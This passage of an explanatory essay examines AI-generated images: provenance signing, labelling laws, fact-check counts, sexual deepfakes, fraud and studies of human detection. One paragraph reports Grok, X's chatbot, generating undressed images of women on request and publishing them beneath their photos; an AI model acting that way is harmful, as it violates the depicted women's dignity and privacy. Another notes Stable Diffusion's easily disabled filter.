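Weatherbed replies, convincingly, that people were not fine after Photoshop. The public learned about retouching and governments passed laws, yet exposure to the pictures still made women feel worse about themselves. This alone doesn't show how much of women's unhappiness is due to retouching, since thin models and peer pressure would exist without it. But familiarity with retouching was supposed to solve the problem and evidently didn't, and there is no obvious reason why familiarity should work better when the model in the advertisement is AI-generated.

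Labels can still be useful for some kinds of picture. A label on an invented photograph of a bombing corrects a belief about whether the bombing happened, and beliefs of that kind do respond to correction, as Guo and colleagues found with false headlines. But somebody has to attach the label. Governments could enforce the retouching laws against advertisers because advertisers have offices and bank accounts and want the public to know who they are, none of which is true of an anonymous person who makes fake pictures.

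### Signing the picture

After the Hajj affair, Reuters announced that it was working with Canon on a system that could detect alterations to digital photographs. Camera makers sold such systems, but the systems did not last. In 2010 ElcomSoft, a Russian software company, published doctored pictures that Canon's verification system accepted as originals.

The modern version of this idea is Content Credentials, a standard for recording provenance from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. When a camera or program saves a picture, it also saves a statement of what it did, such as "captured with this camera" or "generated by AI". It computes a hash, a long number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and signs the statement and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching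 public key, and recompute the hash to check that the picture hasn't changed since it was signed. Each program that edits the picture can add its own signed statement.

A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since. The scene may still be fake, because a camera will sign a photograph of a screen or a staged fight. The labels can also be too crude, which is one reason The New York Times kept its freelancers from using Photoshop 2027.

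The system depends on secure cameras too. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed how to make a Z6III sign a picture it had not taken. Canon's system had failed in much the same way 15 years earlier, but Nikon, unlike Canon, could cancel the signatures.

A more ordinary problem is that screenshots remove the record, as do many websites when they process an upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. The same month Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that major platforms had correctly labelled only about 30 percent of its 516 test posts of AI images and videos. Leading AI companies and platforms had already promised to mark such material, so these tests show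 roughly what voluntary promises had achieved by then.

### Laws for the generators

Governments have since begun to require marks on AI-generated images. These rules differ from the retouching laws mainly in placing the duty first on the company that provides the generator, so an image can carry a mark even if nobody knows who ordered it.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images in a form that software can detect. Those who use the tools, whom the Act calls "deployers", must disclose deepfakes, with lighter rules for evident art and satire. That term excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional activities, so someone who makes a deepfake at home for amusement doesn't have to disclose it, and only the provider's hidden mark identifies the image as generated. The obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, although in November 2025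 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. It is too early to judge the results.

China's labelling rules have been in force since September 2025. They require both a visible label and hidden information inside the file, and they forbid removing either. Platforms must check for the hidden information and warn users about pictures that appear to be generated. A provider may omit the visible label if a customer asks and accepts responsibility for labelling the picture, but it must keep a record for at least six months. Chinese internet services must also verify their users' identities, so people who make pictures anonymously are easier to trace in China than in most countries. This helps the authorities enforce the labelling rules, but it also helps them find dissidents.

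India's rules, which took effect in February 2026, require clear labels and lasting identifying information on realistic synthetic material, but exempt routine editing. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. An earlier draft required the label to cover at least 10 percent of the picture, but the government dropped that requirement.

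All three laws can work when people use a well-known company's app, as most people who make generated images probably do. They are much less effective when someone runs an open model on a home computer, because that person can delete the code that adds the mark. A platform that finds no mark then has to guess whether the image was generated, using detectors that raise false alarms, as the ones for western blots do.

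Signing genuine photographs avoids this difficulty, because a photographer who wants to be believed has a reason to keep the picture's record intact. It is the closest successor to the old practice of asking for the negative. But unsigned pictures will only become suspicious once nearly everyone who takes genuine ones has a device that signs them. People who film a beating or an air strike often have an old phone and a good reason to keep their name off the file.

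## What changes when anyone can make a convincing picture in seconds?

Weatherbed lists the steps needed to fake, by hand, a photograph suggesting that an acquaintance has a drug problem. The forger needs a computer and editing software. Some programs are free, but a year of Photoshop cost $263.88 when she wrote in 2024. He has to find pictures of drug paraphernalia taken from the right angle and in the right light, because a bottle photographed at eye level looks wrong in a picture taken from above. He cuts each object out of its background, matches its colour and exposure to the new scene, smooths the edges, and adds shadows and reflections. Weatherbed acknowledges that AI features in Photoshop had already made some steps easier, such as selecting an object, but one picture still took a good deal of time and practice.

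Her colleague Chris Welch did the same job with Reimagine, a feature on the Google Pixel 9 phone. He tapped an area of a photo and asked for a syringe filled with red liquid, thin lines of crumbled chalk, wine and rubber tubing. The software fitted the objects to the camera angle and the texture of the rug.

Weatherbed concludes that the barrier of skill and time is "gone", which is about right for adding an object to a snapshot. Reimagine didn't make better fakes than an expert could. The Media Leader judged the results similar to what a Photoshop enthusiast could produce in a reasonable time, but thought that speed and free access would make fakes more common. The tool saved experts some time and gave everyone else an ability they had never had. Only a small group could ever do this sort of thing with Photoshop, so the remark that "we've had Photoshop for 35 years" doesn't apply to most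 people.

A forger with a phone still needs a photo of the victim and somebody to show the fake to. Making a fake by hand took long enough for an angry person to calm down, and nobody knows how many fakes that delay prevented.

Companies can restore some of the difficulty of making such pictures. MacRumors' *Google's Pixel AI Image Creation and Editing Tools Are Kind of Terrifying* (2024) reports that The Verge also used Reimagine to add corpses, bombs and disasters to photos. Google was adjusting Pixel Studio, another of the phone's AI tools, in response to reviews, and a news site that had used it to draw cartoon characters taking cocaine could no longer do so. Google later pulled an image generator from Google Earth after one day, according to a TechRadar article cited in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on synthetic visual evidence. But filters miss requests like Welch's,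 because syringes, chalk and wine are each innocent and only the combination is defamatory.

### The moon that the phone recognised

Weatherbed's forger knows that he is faking a picture. Some phones also alter photographs when their owners only meant to take one.

In 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested the zoom on a Samsung phone, which took surprisingly sharp pictures of the moon. According to PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023), the user blurred a picture of the moon until the detail had gone, put it on a computer screen and photographed the screen with the phone. The phone's picture had detail that was not visible in the blurred one. ACS's *Samsung explains fake moon photos* quotes the user's comment that the camera "somehow miraculously knows that [the craters] are there".

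Samsung (2023) responded by explaining the process. At 25 times zoom or more, the phone combines over ten frames into one to reduce noise. If the Scene Optimizer feature is on and an AI model has recognised the moon, a second AI step then enhances the detail. In the early evening, the phone may also make the sky darker than it was. Owners can switch Scene Optimizer off.

Combining ten frames recovers detail that was in the light reaching the sensor, and astronomers have long used the same method. The Reddit test strongly suggests that the AI step instead adds detail from the moon pictures Samsung used to train it.

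The moon always shows the Earth nearly the same face, so the added craters are probably in the right places. The photograph may therefore be accurate even though the camera did not record all of its detail that night. This doesn't matter for a souvenir, but it makes the photograph less reliable as evidence of a new crater. If a phone added detail to distant faces or number plates in the same way, that detail could easily be wrong.

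Cameras have always processed their pictures, which supports the continuity claim, but sharpening or brightening a photograph doesn't require the camera to guess what is in it. Automatic AI edits can also alter the people in a picture. *I'm happy even though it's not real* reports that AI editing now appears in default camera workflows, and cites an analysis of photo restoration which suggests that even minimal "enhancements" can make faces more alike. In the paper's own study, 12 Australians edited their old photos. They changed the surroundings freely but thought it unacceptable to touch a person's identity, so an automatic feature that adjusts faces would change the part they most wanted to keep. Weatherbed mentions complaints that AI tools have given women larger breasts and more revealing clothes without anyone asking.

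Counting altered pictures is a poor way to measure deception, because many honest photographs now contain some machine-made detail. A useful count has to start with pictures that people attached to false claims.

### Counting fakes up to 2023

*AMMEBA*, by Dufour and colleagues, draws on 135,838 English-language fact checks published between the mid-1990s and November 2023. Eighty-three trained raters in India and the United States worked for nearly five months on average and made about 6,000 judgements each. They had to accept each fact check as true rather than investigate the claim themselves. They first recorded whether the false claim depended on a picture, video or sound recording. About 80 percent of recent claims did, and by the end of the period more than 60 percent of those used video.

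For a smaller set of images, the raters then recorded how each one misled. Some were content manipulations, some were context manipulations, and a third group consisted of text, such as a false statement about a cancer cure typed onto a coloured background.

AI-generated images were very rare in these fact checks until the spring of 2023, although newspapers had been warning about them since the late 2010s. Within months, they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits. But content manipulation of all kinds was still the least common of the three groups, and context manipulation was the most common throughout. The groups that took less effort were more common, since writing a caption is easier than typing text onto a picture, which is easier than changing a scene.

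Some of the increase might reflect fact-checkers' excitement. To test this, Dufour and colleagues calculated how many fact checks each image received, which they call the "Hype Index". The index for AI images rose sharply in early 2023, around the time a generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and soon fell back to roughly the level for ordinary edits. But the counts of image types include each image only once, so dozens of articles about the Pope's jacket can't explain the increase by themselves. Fact-checkers may still have started looking harder for AI images.

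The share of false claims that relied on images did not rise when AI images arrived. We would expect this if people were using AI instead of other methods. But fact-checkers can write only so many articles, so their output would not show an increase in the total very well.

The survey has other limits. Fact-checkers choose claims that seem important or popular, and the raters counted an image as AI-generated only if the fact check said so, though Dufour and colleagues noticed several others with the marks of AI. English-language articles may also be a poor guide to the rest of the world. The largest problem now is the survey's end date. Dufour and colleagues wrote that the repeatedly predicted first major event dominated by AI misinformation had yet to materialise.

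### Two wars, four elections and a World Cup

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of European fact-checkers, announced in the headline of *Israel-Iran War* (2025) that AI-generated content was leading the false news for the first time, during the war of June 2025. Each month, EDMO asks its members how many of their articles concerned content created or manipulated with AI, including video and sound as well as still pictures.

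| Month | Fact checks | About AI content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |

The October figures come from NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) and the December ones from EDMO (2026), which called them a record. March 2026 matched a newer record from January. The share then fell to about 11 percent in May before recovering in June. October and June had the same number of AI articles, and the share was higher in June only because the fact-checkers published fewer articles in total. AI content is much more common in fact checks than it was in early 2023, but growth since late 2025 has been uneven.

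British figures show a sharper rise. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) studied the output of the fact-checking charity Full Fact from January 2025 to March 2026. Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24 percent of its fact checks, and the figure would have been 8 percent a year earlier. Of the 112 articles they examined, 33 said AI was definitely involved and another 13 said it almost certainly was. Counting only those 46 would lower the 24 percent to about 10. The earlier 8 percent presumably included suspected cases too, so the increase is probably real even if the level is uncertain.

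The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 is a good test of how far AI has replaced older methods. *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (Thompson, 2026) reported that the New York Times identified more than 110 different AI images and videos about the war in two weeks. Some showed explosions that never happened or ruined streets that nobody had attacked.

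The old methods were also common. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) describes pro-Iranian accounts using old videos to exaggerate the damage from Iranian missiles, and other people passing off video game footage as missile strikes. According to NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*, a video and a photo that supposedly showed a hit on an American aircraft carrier had been online before the war began. Lahiri (2026) reports that Iranian state media used old or manipulated images to support claims of battlefield victories.

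EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) counted 665 March articles about the war and 338 about AI content on any subject. Even if all 338 had concerned the war, they would have made up only 51 percent of the war articles. Some were about other subjects, including elections, so AI content was probably involved in fewer than half of the war articles.

Four European elections that spring followed a similar pattern. In Hungary, supporters of the governing party, Fidesz, circulated deepfakes of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, and somebody generated a picture of a huge crowd cheering the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. In Slovenia, an AI image showed a boy with a rosary and the words "Vote for the SDS party". But EDMO also describes fake accounts, false statements by politicians and invented stories about foreign money. None of its Danish examples involve AI pictures,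 and the main worry in Bulgaria was a network publishing 6,000 articles a month.

By June, EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) was calling Magyar prime minister. The deepfakes didn't prevent his victory, though they may have lost him votes.

EDMO thinks that a fashion for AI-generated videos of World Cup fans, often sexualised, caused much of the rise in June. People made money from these clips. The monthly totals include them alongside faked air strikes, although a clip of an imaginary woman in a football stadium hardly belongs in the same category.

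### Does demand set the limit?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. In their view, producing more misinformation would have little effect because most people see little of it, and the minority who seek it out could already find more than they had time for. They also argued that greater realism adds little, since a crude fake satisfies people who want to believe it. After studying uses of AI in the 2024 elections, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan concluded that much of the deceptive material could have been made cheaply without AI, and that we should pay more attention to why people want it.

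Scholars have argued for a century about how strongly the media affect the public, as Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues explain. After the First World War, many believed that newspapers, film and radio had powerful effects. Studies from the 1940s onwards found that social influences mattered more. By the 1970s some researchers had concluded that the media could have strong effects, but only on certain audiences in certain circumstances. The same three positions have reappeared in the debate about misinformation since 2016, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues use a model based on the third.

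The model considers whether a claim is substantially false, whether enough people believe it for it to cause harm, and whether those people are able and inclined to act on it. By this measure, 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential for harm. Of these, 24 were believed by too few people and 19 were about trivial subjects. The other 46 could have contributed to harms such as financial loss or violence. These figures are judgements of potential harm rather than measurements of actual damage, and Cunliffe-Jones designed the model himself. Researchers in Wisconsin who tested it warned that different users could reach different conclusions. Still, the result supports the sceptics more than headlines about a flood of fakes would suggest.

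The most common stories in the British material also support the sceptics' case. Thirty of the 112 items concerned supposed government charges or limits on personal freedom, such as a £750 fine for using the heating after 9pm or a limit on how many flights people could take each year. Many used AI video or sound to impersonate politicians. A false headline would have served the same purpose, although no genuine video of the prime minister would have. People were spreading rumours about new taxes long before anyone could fake the announcement.

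The newer counts can't show whether the demand argument is right. If it is, the total amount of deception should stay roughly the same, but the figures from EDMO and Full Fact mostly show what proportion of fact checks involved AI. The total number of fact checks has not grown since October 2025, but that number depends on how many articles the fact-checkers have time to write.

Fabricated pictures can multiply much faster than deceptive pictures as a whole. Suppose 100 people each want to post one deceptive picture. Ninety are content with a real photograph and a false caption. The other ten need a scene that doesn't exist, such as a particular politician taking a bribe, and only one of them is good enough with Photoshop to make it. The public therefore sees 91 deceptive pictures, one of them fabricated. If an app then lets all ten make the pictures they want, the number of fabricated pictures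 rises tenfold, from one to ten, but the number of deceptive pictures rises only about 10 percent, from 91 to 100.

A fact-checker who saw every picture would find that fabrications had risen from about 1 percent of the total to 10 percent. If 20 of the 90 people using old photographs then switched to AI because typing a prompt was quicker than searching for a photograph, the share would reach 30 percent with no additional deception. AI's share of fact checks could therefore rise steeply, as it did at Full Fact, while deception rose only slightly.

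The result depends on how many people can make do with something else. Let s be the share of deceivers who need an invented scene, and p the share of those who already have the skill to make one. Once everybody can make one, the number of deceptive pictures is multiplied by

1 / (1 − s × (1 − p))

In the example both are 0.1, which gives 1.10. The result would be 1.82 if half of the deceivers needed an invented scene, and 10 if all of them did.

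The calculation assumes that there are always 100 deceivers and that each makes one picture. Both assumptions favour the sceptics, because an easy tool may tempt people who would never have opened Photoshop, and someone who can make a picture in seconds may post 50. The sceptics can reply that nobody will look at most of the 50.

The calculation also treats all deceptions as equally harmful, but one of the nine additional pictures might do more harm than the original 91. According to an Associated Press headline cited in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon "briefly sends jitters through stock market". An old picture of another burning building might have had the same effect, but only if nobody noticed it was the wrong building.

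The demand argument is strongest for political falsehoods, which were plentiful and easy to produce before AI. It is no reason to worry less about pictures that many people wanted but few could make.

### Sexual images of real people

Sexual images of real people are the clearest case of this, because almost everyone who wants a fake needs an invented scene. Someone who wants a nude picture of a particular colleague can't recaption a photograph of another woman, since the picture has to show the colleague's face.

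*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that before 2022, joining one person's face to another's body in Photoshop took considerable time and experience. AI "nudification" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude, became more available from 2017 but were still limited by the skill they required or by how realistic the results were. In 2022 image generators improved greatly, and one capable model, Stable Diffusion, became free to download. Most early abuse involved celebrities, but within months anybody could be targeted using a few ordinary photographs from social media. The great majority of victims are women and girls.

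Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found 34 providers of these fake images, whose websites had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. It also found 52 Telegram groups for these services, with at least a million users in total. ActiveFence, an online safety company, estimated that the number of discussion threads about making such images of private individuals rose by 400 percent between 2022 and 2023.

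Figures on child sexual exploitation rose even faster. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though some concerned things other than images, such as AI-written guides to grooming. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that the number of photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it found rose by 26,362 percent between 2024 and 2025. The percentage is so large because the 2024 number was small, but material of a type that had hardly existed still became common within a year.

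None of these figures measures how many fake pictures people made. A visitor to a website may leave without making one, and reports can increase because companies get better at reporting. But reports to the American centre rose about fourteenfold in a year, and reporting habits would have to change enormously to cause that if the problem itself were stable. This looks much more like the case where everyone needs an invented scene than the case where a tenth of people do.

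Around the start of 2026, pictures of this kind spread on the social network X. Users replied to women's photographs by asking Grok, the network's chatbot, to undress the women, and the results appeared publicly underneath. A man who uses a separate app still has to decide to send the picture to somebody, but on X the same request made the picture and published it in front of the victim's own followers. X restricted the feature after an international outcry.

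AI image generation does not inevitably lead to widespread sexual images of real people. When OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a few months before Stable Diffusion, it had removed sexual material from the training data. OpenAI also blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, and suspended users for suspicious activity. These measures were imperfect, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of real people on a large scale. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on data that included sexual images and released it with a filter that users could easily disable. Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get past them. If so, the skill that Photoshop required also protected people, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard.

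The continuity claim relies heavily on people learning not to believe what they see, but much of the harm from fake sexual images doesn't depend on belief. A voter who learns that a picture of a politician is fake can ignore it, but a woman whose colleagues have all seen a fake nude picture of her still has to work with them, even if they all know it is fake. Bariach and colleagues cite earlier research in which private individuals had trouble at work and in finding jobs after someone put their likeness into sexual images.

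### Receipts and broken vases

Forged receipts and false damage claims also require a particular picture. A customer who falsely tells a shop that his new vase arrived broken needs a photograph of that vase in pieces. With a generated picture, he can claim a refund without breaking the vase.

The sums are often small, so it matters a lot how long a fake takes to make. If the vase cost $25 and a good fake took three hours by hand, hardly anybody would bother. When it takes 30 seconds, the effort no longer deters people. A shop that had seen little fraud in years of accepting customers' photographs might overestimate how honest its customers were, because some of them just didn't know how to fake a picture in Photoshop.

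Documents support the continuity claim better than vases do. A receipt is mostly printed text, so forging one never took much skill, and people could do it with a word processor. Dufour and colleagues found that fake official documents were surprisingly common among misleading images and seemed to be increasing. They suggest that the wider availability of tools for mocking up documents, such as fake COVID-19 test results, may be one reason. A generator makes the forgery quicker and can make it look like a snapshot of crumpled paper.

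Accountants are nevertheless worried about fake AI-generated invoices, and in March 2026 the ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, published a guide to spotting them. The guide is weaker evidence than a count of fake invoices would be, because professional bodies also warn their members about rare problems.

Businesses have some advantages over the public. An insurer knows its customer's name and bank account, and can cancel the policy or go to the police. It can also ask for the original file, as a photography contest does, or send somebody to look at the damage. An inspection makes sense for a wrecked car, but it would cost more than replacing a $25 vase, so the shop might do better to ask for the pieces back.

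## Are generated images harder to recognise and trace than edited photographs?

A shop that can't inspect a broken vase has to judge the customer's photograph of it. The shop can look for signs of fakery, search the internet for the image's source, or run it through detection software. People used all three methods on edited photographs before AI image generators existed, so we can ask how much worse each one works now.

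### What people can see

*Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) tested people on photographs edited by hand. Nightingale edited them in GIMP, a free program similar to Photoshop. She whitened teeth and removed wrinkles, added or removed objects such as a boat, distorted buildings, and made shadows fall the wrong way. Each participant saw ten photographs, five of them edited, and could look for as long as they liked.

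Participants did only a little better than guessing, judging 66 percent of the photographs correctly in the first experiment and 62 percent in the second, which used new photographs. When asked to locate the edits on a grid laid over the picture, participants in the first experiment found 45 percent of them, while random clicking would have found 24 percent. They noticed physically impossible changes more often than plausible ones, but checking the shadows was never a dependable method. In seven later experiments, reported in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) found that people generally made poor use of errors in shadows and reflections.

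Nightingale and Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, then tested whether people could tell generated faces from real ones, in a study published in 2022. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, 315 paid participants saw 128 faces, half of them real, and got 48.2 percent right, no better than chance. The generated faces came from StyleGAN2, an older program that makes pictures without a written prompt. A second group of 219 people, who had first learned about typical flaws, got 59 percent right, according to Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*.

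Studies of newer generators have been much larger. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) tested 450 AI-generated pictures of people alongside 149 real photographs on a public website. The 450 were the most convincing of more than 3,000 that the researchers made with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a week of data from an online quiz that Microsoft ran in August 2024. The quiz used about 350 real and 700 AI images of people, landscapes and other subjects.

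*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used 70 real portraits and 140 imitations of them, made in July 2025 with ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used pictures much more like that of the broken vase. Its 200 real photographs were of the kind people submit in small disputes, showing things such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Six generators each imitated every photograph.

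In every study in the table, random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The separate figures for the portraits come from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of almost the same group of participants.

| Study | Fakes | People | Fakes spotted | Real photos accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
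| Nightingale and colleagues, experiment 1 | Hand-edited photographs | 707 | 60% | 72% |
| Nightingale and colleagues, experiment 2 | Hand-edited photographs | 659 | 65% | 58% |
| Kamali and colleagues, main phase | Generated pictures of people | 37,568 | 76% | 74% |
| Roca and colleagues | AI images of many subjects | 12,500 | 63% | about 59% |
| Kim and Kim | Generated portraits | 1,664 | 85% | 86% |
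| Tan and colleagues | Generated evidence photographs | 136 | 65% | 64% |

In this table, people scored 85 percent on the generated portraits and only 62 to 66 percent on the hand-edited photographs, but the difference is very weak evidence that AI has made fakes easier to spot.

### Why the scores don't subtract

The biggest problem with these studies is that researchers choose the pictures. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately collected 120 difficult cases, and 165 users got only 54 percent right. That is 31 points below Kim and Kim's result, although Pavão also describes the pictures as relatively simple portraits. Kamali and colleagues excluded every image that more than 90 percent of people had judged correctly, which lowered their average. Nightingale made her edits herself and deliberately made some of them impossible, so her results don't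 show how well people would detect an expert forger's work.

The studies also tested different people, which could change the results even if the pictures were the same. In the portrait study, participants in their twenties scored 88.5 percent and those in their sixties scored 65.9 percent.

Spotting more fakes can also just mean being more suspicious. Between Nightingale's two experiments, the share of edits that people spotted rose from 60 to 65 percent, but the share of real photographs they accepted fell from 72 to 58 percent. In the second experiment everyone had to mark a possible edit on every picture, including the real ones, which may have made them warier. Psychologists separate suspicion from ability with a measure called d′:

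d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of real photos called fake)

Here z is the same conversion the truthiness researchers used. Someone who guesses scores 0, however suspicious they are. Ability in Nightingale's experiments fell from 0.80 to 0.56.

By this measure, the most alarming result in Tan and colleagues' study is better than chance, though still much too poor for deciding whether to pay a claim. People caught 48.5 percent of the fakes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and 51.0 percent of those from Flux 2 Max, rates that Tan and colleagues call indistinguishable from chance. But the same people called only 35.8 percent of the real photographs fake, so they were somewhat more likely to reject a Gemini picture than a real one, and d′ for Gemini is about 0.33.

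Microsoft's quiz had the opposite problem, because about two thirds of the pictures players saw were AI images. A player who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67 percent and beaten the average player.

### Edits against edits

The fairest comparison is between photographs edited by hand and photographs edited with AI. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people from ten countries judged whether single photographs were real or AI-edited. They correctly identified 71.6 percent of the real photographs, almost exactly the same share as in Nightingale's first experiment, and 63.8 percent of the edited ones.

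Because AI editors often alter more than the user selected, the researchers also restored the original pixels everywhere outside the edited area. People spotted only 56.2 percent of these cleaned-up edits. The d′ scores were 0.92 for the ordinary edits and 0.73 for the cleaned-up ones, compared with 0.80 and 0.56 for Nightingale's hand edits. The studies used different pictures, so the small gaps between their scores aren't meaningful, but the results show no sign that AI edits are much harder to see than manual ones.

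In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) studied why people miss AI edits by replacing objects in photographs and using webcams to track where 59 people looked. In one picture, a dog became either a cat or a toaster of the same size. People spent more time looking at large edits, but whether they recognised an edit as fake depended mainly on whether it made sense, so they could look straight at the cat and see nothing wrong. Webcam tracking is imprecise and the study is small, but the result fits Nightingale's finding that people miss plausible changes more often.

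This is a problem for anyone judging evidence, because a forger usually wants a plausible change. In Microsoft's quiz, players spotted fewer than half of the photographs in which AI had replaced one element, a lower rate than for most of the wholly generated pictures. Roca and colleagues warn that they didn't make the different kinds of picture equally difficult. Still, a photograph that is mostly real has fewer flaws for a viewer to notice.

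Wholly generated pictures vary much more. People in their twenties had a d′ of about 2.4 on the portraits, while for the dented cars and spoiled food from the best generator it was about 0.33. Högemann and colleagues showed 104 people landscapes, buildings and interiors, and they spotted 63.7 percent of the AI images overall but only 29 percent of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev. (That generator supplied just five of the pictures, so one or two good ones could have made a large difference.)

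Much of people's success at spotting generated images seems to come from recognising a style. Kim and Kim's participants most often mentioned clues such as skin texture and a painting-like look. Roca and colleagues suggest that the public has learned the polished look of well-known generators, and that pictures resembling amateur snapshots are harder to catch. Judging by style also leads people to mistake real photographs for fakes. Only 12.6 percent of players accepted a genuine picture of American troops in Afghanistan that had strange light and helicopter blades that seemed frozen in the air. In Tan's study, people called 51.3 percent of the real receipts fake, so a shop that relied on its staff to judge receipts by eye might turn away many honest customers.

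### A quiz from 1947

In 1947 Life magazine printed a set of headshots and asked readers which showed criminals and which showed mystery writers. The photography magazine Aperture compares this with a June 2024 New York Times quiz on spotting AI-generated pictures. Life's photographs were real, but the editors had chosen pictures of writers with the lighting and camera angles of mug shots. The critic Fred Ritchin concluded that Life's quiz mostly showed how good the magazine was at directing its readers.

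Aperture objects that the Times quiz removes the context people normally use to interpret pictures, such as who published them and why. Someone who can't tell whether a photograph of a celebrity is real may still know not to trust the account that posted it. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), a paper about a Reddit forum where people investigate suspicious pictures together, makes the related point that earlier research typically relies on fixed pictures and explicit tests.

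The objection is right about news. But many AI pictures on social media are less deceptive than the ones in tests. In *Crafting Synthetic Realities*, Peng, Qian and colleagues (2024) collected photorealistic AI images from accounts that specialised in them and found that about 60 percent combined things nobody would normally see together. Most people can tell that such a picture isn't real without examining details like shadows.

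But context can't help much when there is hardly any, as with a refund claim from a new customer. The tests may also overstate people's ability to spot fakes, because everyone taking one knows that some of the pictures are fake. Someone scrolling through holiday photographs has no such warning and rarely looks at each one for half a minute, the typical time in Nightingale's first experiment. We can't tell from these studies whether people do better or worse in ordinary life.

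### One false profile, two searches

Finding out where a picture came from works better than staring at it. A reverse image search uses a picture as the query instead of words. The search engine reduces the picture to a compact numerical description and compares it with the descriptions of pictures it has already collected. It can often find a cropped or resized copy, but may miss one that has been heavily edited.

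Suppose a man on a dating site says he is Daniel, a marine engineer from Aberdeen. After two weeks of friendly messages, he asks a woman for money, and she decides to check his profile picture.

If Daniel's picture is a stock portrait, the search may take her to a library page titled "Smiling mature man outdoors". The page names the photographer and offers 30 more pictures from the same session, some of which show the same man dressed as a dentist. She may also find him in an advertisement for hearing aids. These results would be strong evidence that the profile is fake, though she can't be completely certain, since models use dating sites too.

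If Daniel's picture is an edited photograph of someone else, the search may find the version before the edit. That would expose the fake, and by laying one picture over the other she could also see exactly what he changed, which people in Nightingale's experiments often couldn't work out by eye. Readers of the Los Angeles Times could make the same comparison with Brian Walski's picture from Basra. When the picture is real but has a false caption, an earlier copy often comes with the true date and place.

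Suppose somebody generated Daniel from a prompt. The search finds nothing, or only pictures of other grey-haired men in blue jumpers. No photographer took his picture, and there is no earlier version to compare it with. Kim and colleagues write that AI-generated faces are already used in fake social media profiles on a large scale.

Finding nothing doesn't prove that Daniel is fake, because most honest people's photographs aren't in a search engine's collection either. But it used to be mildly reassuring. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 profiles, 100 are false, and a search finds nothing for any of the 900 honest ones. If the false profiles all use stock portraits and the search exposes 80 of them, 20 of the remaining 920 profiles are false, or about 2 percent. If the false profiles all use newly generated faces, the search exposes none, and 10 percent of the profiles that pass are false,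 the same share as before the search.

These numbers are made up, but others give the same result. If a search can't catch the liars, it no longer gives her evidence that a man is honest.

This contrast has exceptions. An edited photograph may have an original that nobody else can find because it never left the forger's phone, as would be the case for most snapshots altered with a tool like Google's Reimagine. A generated picture can acquire a history after it appears. If a scammer uses the same face for 40 profiles, a search may find the other 39, and once fact-checkers have written about a viral fake, a search will usually bring up their articles. Daniel's face may even have come from a stock library that sells AI images, and the library's page might identify it as AI-generated. But the first person to receive a new generated picture has no such history to find.

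She could ask for more pictures instead. This used to be a good test, because a generator rarely drew the same invented man twice. Högemann and colleagues note that newer models can keep a character consistent across settings, so Daniel can now send a picture of himself on a ship. She would do better to check things outside the picture, for example by ringing the company he says he works for.

A false image is also harder to correct publicly when there is no original. A fact-checker who finds the source of an old flood photograph can show readers which flood it was. If the image is generated, the fact-checker has to show that no flood happened, perhaps by calling people who live there, and has no real photograph to compare it with.

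### What forensic software looks for

Software can look for traces that people can't see, which in an edited photograph are mostly signs that one part doesn't match the rest. Every camera sensor has tiny irregularities that leave a faint, stable pattern of noise in its pictures, and an object pasted in from elsewhere interrupts the pattern. The pasted part may also be compressed differently, because the usual JPEG format discards some detail each time someone saves a file. Other programs search for repeated patches left by cloning, or check whether the shadows all fit the same light position.

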